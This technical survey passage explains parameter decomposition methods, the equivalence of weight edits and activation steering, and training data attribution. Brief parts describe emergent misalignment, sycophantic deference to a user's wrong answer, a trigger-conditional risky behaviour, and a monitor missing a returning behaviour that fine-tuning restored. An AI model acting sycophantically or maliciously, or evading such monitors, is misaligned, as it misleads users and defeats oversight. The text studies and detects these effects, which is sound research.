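Random masks mostly test the average case. Suppose 1,000 supposedly unneeded subcomponents each change a logit by 0.01, half upwards and half downwards. With all of them on, the effects cancel, and random masks typically leave an error of only about 0.09. But keeping the 500 that push upwards and removing the others shifts the logit by 5. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions on a language model with random masks only, they found masks that made the reconstruction worse than random.

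The version they published in May 2026, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore also uses gradient ascent to search for the most damaging masks. Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses. Two use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. Two others use *s*, the sum of |*g*|ᵖ for one subcomponent over all tokens in a batch.

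| Loss | Quantity to minimise | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence from the original output under the worst masks found | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | KL divergence from the original output under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | Sum of *s* over subcomponents, per token | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Sum of *s* log₂(1 + *s*) over subcomponents, per token | 0.0001 |
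| Weight difference | Mean squared gap between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents | 10,000,000 |

The exponent *p* falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the importance loss increasingly approximates a count of the active subcomponents. Any remaining difference between the weights and the sum of the subcomponents goes into a leftover part, which is never supposed to be necessary.

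The frequency loss is included because a rank-one matrix can still do two unrelated jobs. If such a subcomponent matters on 100 tokens, 50 for each job, splitting it in two leaves the importance loss at 100 but lowers the frequency loss from 100 × log₂ 101 (about 666) to 2 × 50 × log₂ 51 (about 567). Training therefore favours the split.

An adversary that could tune its masks to a single input would be too strict a test. In superposition, the parts a model is not using still add a little interference, which is harmless because it mostly cancels. Such an adversary could choose masks that make the interference add up instead, and a sound decomposition would then fail. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same masks on every text in a batch, so that it has to exploit faults that recur.

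### Ten thousand parts of a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents and left out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. By the end, 9,972 subcomponents were alive, meaning that their average causal importance was above one in a million. About 205 of these, or 2.1 percent, were active at any one token.

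The next table shows how well the subcomponents predict text without the leftover part. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
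| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Language models make most of their progress early in training, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a large share of the training. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero gives a model no better than the original was after about an eighth of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with an SAE for a single layer of GPT-4, which recovered 10 percent of that model's training, although the comparison assumes that both models were trained with similar efficiency.

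The decomposition also fails when the masks are chosen adversarially. After 20 steps of searching for damaging masks, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. It rose to 1.35 after 40 steps, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave each of the 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so masking some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents can ruin the output completely. Part of this may be interference that a sound decomposition would also show, but Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much robustness to demand, and they think substantially more is achievable.

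### The comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs at once, either with transcoders or with the active VPD subcomponents. VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts, whether the researchers counted parts per matrix, parts per MLP or the parameters inside the active parts. But they had trained VPD to reproduce the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's activations, which favours VPD in a test of the final output.

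They then trained the transcoders on the final output as well. Each transcoder was trained either on the original model's activations (clean inputs) or on activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. They tested every version on both kinds of input. The table shows the rise in loss, which was smallest when a transcoder was tested on the kind of input it had been trained on.

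| Method | Clean inputs | Inputs with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD no longer has the lowest loss, but it is far more stable. The transcoders seem to have learned both to imitate the MLPs and to compensate for a particular pattern of errors. A faithful copy of each MLP would do about equally well in both tests, so VPD's stability is better evidence for it than the first comparison was.

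VPD also seems to split features less. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) repeated the decomposition with half to four times as many subcomponents, and the number alive stayed about the same. In the test where 57 percent of transcoder latents had multiple matches, 2.7 percent of VPD subcomponents did. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because two VPD runs do not match each other closely. Vigouroux and Sharkey found that when only the random seed differs, a subcomponent's vectors have an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 with their closest counterparts in the other run. The test's threshold for a match was 0.5, so few subcomponents could have had two matches.

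### Attention spread over several heads

Activation patching usually treats each attention head as a unit, as in GPT-2 small's 26-head circuit for identifying indirect objects. But a model can spread one computation over several heads, and a subcomponent of an attention matrix can span all the heads in a layer.

An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier one. In the second layer of the Pile model, Bushnaq and colleagues found a query subcomponent that mattered on 96.7 percent of tokens and a key subcomponent that mattered on 99.8 percent. Together they make the model attend to recent tokens. One head does this most strongly, but both subcomponents have substantial weights in other heads. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query subcomponents had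 little effect. Someone patching one head at a time would have found several partial causes instead of one shared mechanism.

Another query subcomponent in the same layer responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It usually has high causal importance only after words such as "it" or "there", as in "there is", and not after "she" or "they". This is because it works with two key subcomponents, one for "it" and one mainly for "there". If neither word appears earlier in the text, the query has nothing to match and so has little effect on attention.

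### Six subcomponents or 150

After "The princess lost", the Pile model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents behind this prediction in two ways. In one, they required only that the chosen subcomponents produce "her". Six were enough, and they gave "her" a probability of 0.895. Some carry the information that a princess is female from one token to the next. The others respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely.

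The six subcomponents do not fully explain the prediction. Keeping them fully on and letting an adversary choose masks for the others reduced the probability of "her" to less than 0.0005. Requiring the prediction to survive such masks raised the number of subcomponents needed to 150, and even then the adversary could lower the probability to 0.443. The six are sufficient for the answer when everything else is off, but in the intact model other subcomponents also push towards different words, and something has to counteract them.

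The same problem could affect any method that selects a small circuit by switching off everything else. One warning sign is that the circuit predicts the answer more confidently than the full model, as it does here.

### Editing one subcomponent

A rank-one subcomponent reads one direction and writes another, so an investigator can change what it does without changing when it activates. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on a subcomponent that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, but rarely on the same character elsewhere. They replaced its output vector with a multiple of the direction that makes the token "o" more likely. The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

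Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with LoRA fine-tuning of the same matrix, trained to predict "o" while changing as little else as possible. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the model's predictions less than the manual edit did around emoticons, but more on text in general. With 947 examples, it did better than the manual edit on both measures. They had also picked a task for which the model had several specialised subcomponents. The edit is good evidence that the subcomponent does what its label suggests, but it does not show that decomposition is a better way to edit models.

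### Cost and targeted decomposition

Decomposing even this small model took 400,000 training steps. The network that predicts causal importance is an eight-layer transformer, and its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps decompose.

Targeted parameter decomposition, which Vigouroux and Sharkey introduced in July 2026, reduces the computation needed by finding only the parts that process chosen inputs. Training uses two streams of text, the target inputs and a sample of the model's ordinary training data. Each matrix has a catch-all part that holds everything the subcomponents leave out. The catch-all stays fully on for the ordinary text, but on target text an adversary can reduce or remove it, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output without relying on it.

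The second stream is needed because a narrow set of inputs produces only some of the possible activations. Without it, a subcomponent could be correct on the target text but arbitrary on other text. When Vigouroux and Sharkey left it out, removing almost any subcomponent disrupted the model on unrelated text.

After trials on toy models and two short prompts, they used the method to find the parts of the Pile model that process CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. The search used about 7 percent as much computation as the full decomposition and found 1,638 subcomponents. A model built from these alone behaved much like the original on CSS but failed on everything else, often repeating "the" when given English text. One subcomponent was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python.

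They then decomposed a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings, about the size of GPT-2 small. They studied how it completes two common lines of Python, "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". When they removed the subcomponents specific to one line, the model stopped making that completion, and its behaviour on other text barely changed. Swapping the output vectors within two pairs of subcomponents made the model complete "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". Vigouroux and Sharkey had chosen these pairs in advance and tried no others. Swapping is a stronger test than removal because training had not optimised the decomposition for swaps.

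A targeted decomposition can still merge separate mechanisms, because nothing in the method keeps two mechanisms apart if they are always active together on the target inputs. In the four-layer model, the targeted decomposition needed only 77 subcomponents for the two Python lines, whereas the full decomposition activates 1,708 on the same text.

It can also miss backups, the components behind self-repair. If two mechanisms do the same job, a method that rewards using few parts may keep one and leave the other in the catch-all. This happened in a toy model that Vigouroux and Sharkey trained to do the same task twice, and the CSS decomposition shows early signs of it. Someone who wanted to erase a fact could remove every subcomponent they found and still leave a working copy behind. Full decomposition has the same weakness.

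### Larger models

Cao and colleagues tested decomposition on single matrices from models with up to 8 billion parameters. They think that VPD struggles in deep models because its training signal for each matrix comes largely from the model's final output, many layers later. Their alternative, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), trains the parts to reproduce the output of the matrix itself. It trains an SAE at the same time, and each latent switches one part of the matrix on or off. Every part therefore has a feature that indicates when the model uses it.

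To measure how coherent the parts were, they showed a language model four texts on which a part was active and one on which a different part was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would score 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder for one matrix | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

They also chose the parts that most affected a particular feature and deleted them from the weights. In Qwen-3-8B, deleting the parts chosen with ASPD confined the change to that feature 6.7 times as well as deleting random parts. The figure was 2.5 for the transcoder and 0.9 for VPD, which was slightly worse than random.

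These results suggest that VPD is hard to scale, but Cao and colleagues trained the VPD versions themselves, and another team might have found better settings. They also left two of VPD's conditions out of ASPD because these had mixed or negative effects on the scores. The conditions were that the parts add up to the weights and that any combination of unneeded parts can be removed. ASPD gives readable parts and fairly precise edits in a large model, but it lacks VPD's main safeguard against parts that reproduce the model's output using a different computation.

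In GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 matrices and found parts that correspond to known steps in the indirect object circuit. For example, deleting one query part and one key part from an S-inhibition head largely removed its attention to the repeated name. Other parts were too broad, such as one that responded to any token that follows a name, but the task depends on the token that follows "John".

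### Whether this is a new framework

Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition, in which the direction a part reads also determines when it is active. This strengthens the objection that parameter decomposition may replace activations with parameters but keep the assumption that a sparse description is a true one. Like the activation-based methods, parameter decomposition trains a large dictionary of simple parts, rewards the use of few at a time, and relies on examples of text to name them.

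Bushnaq and colleagues reply that staying within the original weights matters. Training a transcoder requires guessing the form of the computation in advance, by choosing the number and type of its units. Parameter components are only a new set of coordinates for the existing weights, so every combination of them is a model that the original architecture could implement. The method also requires that unneeded components be removable in any combination, which is a test that a false decomposition can fail.

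The reply is convincing about the constraints but less so about the goal. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that a short description of the weights is only a stand-in for a short description of the computation, and that they have no principled measure of how simple a part is. Their graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given prompt, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from a graph alone. That would require knowing how subcomponents combine when they feed into the same neuron, which Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study.

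## When a weight edit and an activation shift do the same thing

Editing a model's weights and adding a vector to its activations can have exactly the same effect. When they do, an investigator can turn a direction found in the activations into a permanent weight edit, or use a single vector to describe what fine-tuning did. But most weight changes have effects that no fixed vector can reproduce.

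### Two exact cases

A linear layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W* and adds a fixed vector *b*, called the bias. Steering its output gives

*Wx* + *b* + α*v* = *Wx* + (*b* + α*v*)

so adding α*v* to the output is the same as adding it to the bias. This holds only if the experimenter steers at every token, because the bias acts at every token. The layer also needs a bias. Llama models have none in the layers that write to the residual stream, and no change to *W* can take its place, because *Wx* is zero whenever *x* is zero. That is why Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, can treat a steering vector as a parameter change, while Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, say that weight matrices cannot absorb one. The first group includes biases among the parameters and the second considers only matrices.

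Removing a direction works without a bias. If *r* is a vector of length 1 and *y* = *Wx*, then

*y* − *r*(*r*ᵀ*y*) = (*I* − *rr*ᵀ)*Wx*

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. Replacing *W* with (*I* − *rr*ᵀ)*W* therefore removes *r* from the output on every input. For example, let *r* = (1, 0) and let *W* have rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). The input (1, 1) gives (3, 3), and removing *r* leaves (0, 3). The edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (0, 3), so it gives (0, 3) directly.

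This edit covers only one layer. To keep *r* out of the residual stream altogether, an experimenter has to edit every matrix that writes to the stream, including the table that turns tokens into vectors. Glass and colleagues also strengthen a direction by replacing *W* with *W* + *a* *rr*ᵀ*W*, where *a* is a positive number. This multiplies the amount of *r* the layer already writes, so it has no effect on inputs where that amount is zero, whereas steering adds the same vector to the activations on every input.

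### Shifts that depend on the input

The simplest change to a weight matrix adds a rank-one matrix *ua*ᵀ, which shifts the output for an input *x* by *u*(*a*ᵀ*x*). The shift is always along *u*, but its size and sign depend on *x*. With *u* = (1, 0) and *a* = (0, 1), the output shifts by (2, 0) for the input (1, 2) and by (−1, 0) for the input (1, −1). No fixed vector added to the output can reproduce both shifts. The closest is their average, (0.5, 0), which is off by 1.5 for each input.

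Xu and colleagues put the main methods into one formula:

(*W* + *m*₁Δ*W*)*x* + (*b* + *m*₂Δ*b*)

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are strengths, Δ*W* is a change to the matrix and Δ*b* is a change to the bias. LoRA restricts Δ*W* to a product *BA* of two thin matrices, which is a sum of a few rank-one terms. The table shows how many numbers each method sets for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs.

| Method | Shift in the output (strength 1) | Numbers to set |
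|---|---|---|
| Full update of the layer | Δ*Wx* + Δ*b* | 16,781,312 |
| LoRA with rank 8 | *BAx* | 65,536 |
| Steering vector | Δ*b* | 4,096 |

Any weight update can be written as an activation shift if the shift may depend on the input in any way, since one can define the shift as the new output minus the old one. The comparison is informative only when a shift much simpler than the update has the same effect.

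### Matching fine-tuning with a trained shift

In March 2026, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out which shifts can imitate fine-tuning when the changes are small. The MLP in most current models computes a hidden vector *m* from its input *h* and outputs *W*ₔ*m*. Fine-tuning changes that output by approximately

*W*ₔΔ*m* + (Δ*W*ₔ)*m*

Steering before the MLP can produce the first term by changing *m*, but it cannot produce the second. Suppose the MLP has one neuron with output vector (1, 0). Whatever the input, it writes some multiple of (1, 0). If fine-tuning changes the output vector to (1, 0.5), the neuron writes (2, 1) instead of (2, 0) when its activation is 2. No change to the original MLP's input could produce (2, 1), but adding (0, 1) after the MLP would.

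Adila and colleagues treat this term as the only difference, which slightly overstates what steering can do. Two matrices compute *m* from *h*. Fine-tuning can change them independently, but a single shift in *h* would have to reproduce the effects of both changes.

They recommend steering at the end of the whole block, after the MLP's output has joined the residual stream. For a fixed vector the choice between these last two sites makes no difference, because adding *v* to the MLP's output or to the stream immediately afterwards gives the same sum. It matters here because their shifts depend on the activation they are applied to:

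*h* → *h* + *W*₂*f*(*W*₁*h*)

*W*₁ reduces the activation to a few numbers (8 in the main experiments), *f* is an optional nonlinear function, and *W*₂ converts the result back into a vector. A shift computed only from the MLP's output has no direct access to what attention added to the residual stream. In the Llama model measured, the MLP's output was only 40 to 70 percent as large as the block's output.

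They trained such shifts at every layer and compared them with full fine-tuning on six tests of reading, reasoning, mathematics and long inputs. The table gives the average difference in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Fixed vectors | Input-dependent, rank 1 | Input-dependent, rank 8 | LoRA, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.6 | −2.8 | −0.2 | −2.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −4.7 | −1.5 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
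| Qwen3-4B | −3.4 | −2.4 | −0.9 | +0.8 |

The rank-8 shifts came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning with about 0.04 percent as many trained parameters. LoRA had roughly ten times as many trained parameters as the shifts, and did worse than them on the two smaller models but better on Qwen.

The fixed vectors did less well, even though gradient descent had trained one for each layer on the task itself, which gives them an advantage over a difference in means. In Qwen, most of their shortfall came from ListOps, a test of nested operations on long lists, where they scored 11.8 points below full fine-tuning and the rank-8 shifts scored only 3.1 below. The main result is therefore about shifts that depend on the input. Without the function *f*, which made little difference in the larger models, such a shift multiplies *h* by *I* + *W*₂*W*₁, which amounts to inserting a small set of new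 weights into the residual stream. The experiment shows that the residual stream is an efficient place to train weights, but gives much less evidence about whether a concept direction can replace fine-tuning.

Adila and colleagues also show that each method can express functions the other cannot. Suppose a block outputs *x* + *F*(*x*), where *F* replaces negative numbers with zero, and the target is 2*x* + 3*F*(*x*), which equals 5 when *x* is 1 and −2 when *x* is −1.

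- Fine-tuning the MLP's output weight changes only the multiple of *F*(*x*). When *x* is −1, *F*(*x*) is zero, so the output stays at −1.
- A linear shift after the block scales the whole sum. The outputs start at 2 and −1 and keep that ratio, so they can never be 5 and −2.
- Using both works. Fine-tuning makes the block compute *x* + 1.5*F*(*x*), and the shift doubles it.

This is a simplified block in which *F* stays fixed. A real model could get around the limits by changing other layers. When Adila and colleagues trained LoRA and activation shifts together, the two methods at first learned nearly the same directions, so the researchers constrained their outputs to be at right angles. The constrained combination scored highest or tied for highest in five of nine comparisons with full fine-tuning and with each method alone. This modestly supports the idea that the methods complement each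 other.

### When fine-tuning adds one direction

Fine-tuning sometimes has much the same effect as adding a steering vector to a model's activations. A model trained only to pick the risky option in a series of choices may later describe itself as risk-seeking, although no training example described the model. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied several cases like this in Gemma 3 12B in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They trained a LoRA adapter on one layer's MLP and recorded the vector it added at each of 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

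Nearly all pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1. The LoRA had rank 64, so it could have written in 64 different directions, but it had learned to add varying amounts of a single one. Using the average of the recorded vectors as a fixed steering vector reproduced some of the generalisation, though less reliably than the LoRA itself. Vectors trained from scratch did about as well as the LoRA or better on these tasks. But repeating the training on another task with different random seeds produced vectors that had low cosine similarity with one another, so a vector that works as well as the fine-tuned weights is not necessarily the one those weights add.

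A fixed vector can also have an effect that depends on the input, because later layers combine it with the rest of the prompt. The researchers trained one vector to make the model choose risky options only when a trigger appeared. They added it to every prompt, and it produced this conditional behaviour on new examples of the same kind. The trigger stopped working when they restored the unsteered model's attention queries at the last token, so the vector had apparently made the model attend to the trigger.

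Preference training can also resemble steering, as with the common method direct preference optimisation (DPO). If the preferred and rejected answers are single tokens, the difference between their logits is (*w*₊ − *w*₋) · *h*, where *h* is the final activation and *w*₊ and *w*₋ are the output matrix's vectors for the two tokens. Moving *h* in the direction *w*₊ − *w*₋ raises this difference fastest, whatever the prompt. For this reason, *MetaSteer* (2026) describes a small amount of DPO as approximately adding a fixed vector, but notes that the formula gives no common direction when the pair of tokens varies. For example, preferring "helium" to "hydrogen" pushes *h* in a different direction from preferring "Paris" to "Rome".

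Reasoning seems harder to reduce to a fixed vector. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), a rank-one LoRA recovered 73 to 90 percent of the performance of full fine-tuning in Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. Steering with the LoRA's directions was inconclusive, because it had little noticeable effect below about 50 times the normal activation size, and above that the model kept producing the token "Wait". Each rank-one update adds the same direction at every token, scaled by the factor *a*ᵀ*x*, which varies with the input. A fixed vector lacks only this factor, which probably contains much of what the model learned in training.

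### Translating in both directions

In October 2026, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, proposed a general way to turn a weight update into a steering vector. They multiply the update by a strength *s* and measure how an activation begins to change as *s* rises from zero:

*h*(*x*, *s*) ≈ *h*(*x*, 0) + *s* · ∂*h*/∂*s*

The derivative ∂*h*/∂*s* is a direction in activation space, but it differs from prompt to prompt, so Kunda and colleagues average it over many prompts. For the rank-one update above, the two derivatives are (2, 0) and (−1, 0), and their average would be (0.5, 0). The translation is inaccurate if the activation responds nonlinearly to *s* or if the derivative varies a lot between inputs. They prove bounds on both errors.

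They trained LoRA adapters for three writing styles in three models with up to 7 billion parameters, then tested every combination of styles. The table shows how often the output had each intended style when the adapters were merged into the weights, and when vectors derived from the adapters were used instead.

| Style | Merged weights | Steering vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Elaborate analogies | 74.8% | 19.8% |
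| Bullet points | 94.4% | 65.9% |
| Archaic, sophisticated language | 70.6% | 53.6% |
| Average | 79.9% | 46.4% |

The best existing steering method averaged 30.3 percent, so a weight update is a good source of steering vectors. But the vectors lose much of the update's effect. Part of the gap may arise because the merged adapters acted at every layer and the vectors at only one. The loss is largest for analogies, where one would expect a fixed direction to do worst because an analogy's content has to change with every question.

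*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse and uses a steering vector *v* to choose weight edits. It adds a rank-one matrix λ*uk*ᵀ to the output weights *W* of each attention head and MLP neuron. The vector *u* has the direction of *v*, and *k* has the direction of *W*ᵀ*v*, so the edit acts most on the inputs for which the component already writes along *v*. The strength λ is positive if the component writes towards *v* on average, negative if it writes away from it, and zero if the alignment is weak.

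The shift is λ*u*(*k*ᵀ*h*), which depends on the input *h*, so the edit does not reproduce the steering vector. With these choices, the edit has the same form as Glass and colleagues' *a* *rr*ᵀ*W*, with a separate value of *a* for each component, and it scales existing contributions up or down. Sun and colleagues report that, at matched performance on other tasks, the edits beat the strongest steering method by 17.2 percent on safety, 9.8 percent on truthfulness and 12.2 percent on shortening the model's reasoning. In these tests, knowing which components to change helped more than copying the vector's effect exactly.

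### A shared trade-off

Weight updates and steering vectors also fail in similar ways when they are too strong. Xu and colleagues measured this with pairs of answers to the same prompt, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite. They define preference by the ratio of the two answers' probabilities and utility by their sum, which estimates how likely the model is to give a sensible answer of either kind. If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1, the preference is 3 to 1 and the utility is 0.4. If stronger steering changes them to 0.09 and 0.01, the preference rises to 9 to 1 but the utility falls to 0.1.

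Xu and colleagues varied the strength of trained weight updates, LoRA and steering vectors in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In each case the log odds of the preference rose roughly in a straight line and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and fell on both sides. They suggest that all three methods push activations out of the region that later layers can process. Curves based on this idea usually explained more than 95 percent of the variation, but the preference curve has up to nine adjustable numbers, so a close fit is weak evidence for this mechanism.

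The training method mattered more than whether the intervention changed activations or weights. On ten concepts from the AXBENCH benchmark in Gemma, a difference in means scored 1.06 out of 2, while a single vector trained with an objective that rewards both preference and utility scored 1.65. With the same objective, LoRA scored 1.64 and a full update of the layer's weights scored 1.62. A well-trained fixed vector was therefore enough, at least for putting a concept into a model's answers.

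### Steering with a difference of weights

An investigator can also build a direction in the space of weights. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, call their method contrastive weight steering. It has four steps:

1. Use system prompts to make a model answer simple questions with a trait, such as sycophancy, and with its opposite.
2. Remove the system prompts and fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers, giving weights θ₊ and θ₋.
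3. Subtract to get the direction *w* = θ₊ − θ₋.
4. Add a multiple of *w* to the original weights θ₀, or to the weights of another model fine-tuned from θ₀. A negative multiple reduces the trait.

Subtracting one fine-tune's weight changes from the other's removes what they share, as in a difference in means. Suppose one fine-tune changes two weights by (0.3, 0.2) and the other changes them by (−0.1, 0.2). The shared 0.2, which might come from the length or format of the answers, cancels and leaves (0.4, 0). As with any contrast, the result can still contain confounds.

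On questions unlike those used to build the directions, weight steering often controlled behaviour better than activation steering could without damaging the model's general abilities. For sycophancy, the advantage was clearest in the content of the answers, as activation steering tended to change only their tone. Fierro and Roger also steered models towards malicious behaviour to test how far each method generalised. Activation steering generalised less well to multiple-choice questions about ethical decisions, and it more often left the model's final answer inconsistent with its written reasoning.

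Weight steering could also reduce side effects of other training. In one experiment, a model learned to find greatest common divisors from examples where the user's suggested answer was always right, and the researchers then tested it on examples where the suggestion was always wrong. Subtracting the sycophancy direction made the model defer less to the user while preserving much of what it had learned about the task.

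These results favour weight steering, but the main comparison used only one kind of activation steering, which builds vectors for personality traits by difference in means. Stronger trained vectors, like those of Xu and colleagues, might have narrowed the gap. The checks for side effects were also mostly narrow multiple-choice tests.

Fierro and Roger then used weight directions to detect emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. They measured the cosine similarity between the weight change from each fine-tune and an "evil" weight direction. With a few exceptions, the similarity was higher for datasets that cause emergent misalignment than for harmless ones. The method needs no prompt that makes the model misbehave, so it might reveal rare behaviour that ordinary tests miss. They call the evidence preliminary,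 and the method may detect only the kinds of misalignment that people can already write examples of.

### Equal effects without equal explanations

Two interventions can match exactly in their output although the model performs only one of them. Suppose an instruction in the prompt changes the output of attention at some token from *a* to *a* + *δ*. The next matrix then computes *W*(*a* + *δ*). Without the instruction, the edited matrix

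*W* + *Wδa*ᵀ/‖*a*‖²

gives the same result when it receives *a*, because *a*ᵀ*a*/‖*a*‖² is 1. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the whole effect of a prompt on a transformer block can take this form, together with a change to a bias. They call the weight update implicit, because the hardware never carries it out.

The match is exact only if the weights change at every token, because *a* and *δ* do. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) looked for one permanent edit that approximates all these changes. The best single vector is the average of the *δ*s, which is a difference in means, and least squares gives the best single matrix. After the edit, Gemma 3 1B added lists of numbers without the instruction as accurately as the original model did with it. When naming capital cities, the original model was 79 percent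 accurate with the instruction, and the edited model was 48 percent accurate without it.

Two models can give the same outputs on one set of inputs for different reasons, and testing how they respond to further changes can reveal the difference. Deleting the instruction stops the prompted model from adding the numbers but does not affect the edited one. Likewise, if fine-tuning had made hydrogen the model's default answer, removing the user's opinion from the question would not restore helium.

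Glass and colleagues built an edit for brevity into the weights of five models and then fine-tuned them on ordinary instruction data. In one of them, SOLAR-10.7B, the edit had shortened answers from 126.5 tokens to 72.1, and fine-tuning brought them back to 128.2. Yet fine-tuning had undone at most 0.1 percent of the edit, measured along the edited direction. Something else in the weights had cancelled its effect, and the researchers did not establish what. In three of the other models, answers stayed short after fine-tuning.

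Across all the runs, the fine-tuning updates were almost at right angles to the change that would have reversed the edit. A monitor that compared updates with that one weight direction would probably have missed the returning behaviour, so a low similarity does not show that a behaviour is absent.

To explain a fine-tuned model, an investigator can measure the activation shift inside that model, as Wang and colleagues did, instead of searching for any vector with the same effect. The new weights do add the measured shift, but the behaviour may not depend on it. To test this, the investigator can remove the shift from the fine-tuned model and check whether the behaviour disappears on new prompts.

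## Tracing a behaviour to its training data

Removing a learned shift from a fine-tuned model shows whether a behaviour depends on that shift, but not which training examples produced it. If a model answers "hydrogen" because the user believes that is the answer, some of its training examples presumably rewarded agreement. To look for these examples, training data attribution estimates how the model would differ if it had been trained without each one.

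### Leaving out one example

Most methods target the leave-one-out effect. A researcher trains a model on the full dataset and measures some score *f*, such as its loss on the answer "hydrogen". They then remove one example *z*, retrain the model from scratch and measure *f* again. The change in *f* is the effect of *z*. Repeating this for each of a million examples would take a million extra training runs, so researchers estimate the effect instead.

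Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to neural networks in 2017, replace the retraining with a calculation. They give *z* a little extra weight ε in the training loss and work out how the model's best parameters θ would move:

change in θ per unit of ε = −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*)

change in *f* per unit of ε = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*)

The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) has one number for each parameter and points in the direction that raises the loss on *z* fastest. The Hessian *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves. In directions where it curves sharply, even a small change to the parameters raises the average loss quickly, so *z* can move them only slightly. Multiplying the gradient by *H*⁻¹ accounts for this. Removing *z* from a training set of *n* examples corresponds to ε = −1/*n*.

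Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, the training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on a number *y* is ½(θ − *y*)². The best θ is the average, 3. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the number 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so θ rises by 3 per unit of ε. Leaving out the 6 corresponds to ε = −1/3, so the predicted θ is 2, while the true new average is 1.5. With 1,000 numbers instead of three, the predicted change would be only 0.1 percent too small.

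The main obstacle in a language model is the Hessian. For a model with a billion parameters, it has 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store or invert. Gradient similarity replaces *H* with the identity matrix, which leaves a dot product between two gradients. K-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates its part of the Hessian using two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this means storing about 34 million numbers instead of 280 trillion. EK-FAC adds a correction to K-FAC that requires another pass through the data.

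Ignoring the Hessian can reverse the ranking of training examples. Suppose *H* = diag(100, 1), the gradient of *f* is (1, 1), and two training examples have gradients (3, 0) and (0, 2). Ignoring sign, gradient similarity gives them scores of 3 and 2. Including the inverse Hessian changes the scores to 0.03 and 2, because the rest of the data constrain the first parameter so tightly that one example barely changes it.

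Even with an exact Hessian, the formula would still have problems, because it assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers rarely train that far and that the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The usual fixes make the Hessian invertible but move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect. That effect is itself an awkward target, because it varies with the randomness of training and can miss what examples do as a group. If 100 documents teach the same habit, removing any one of them may change nothing, much as ablating one attention head may change nothing when other heads compensate.

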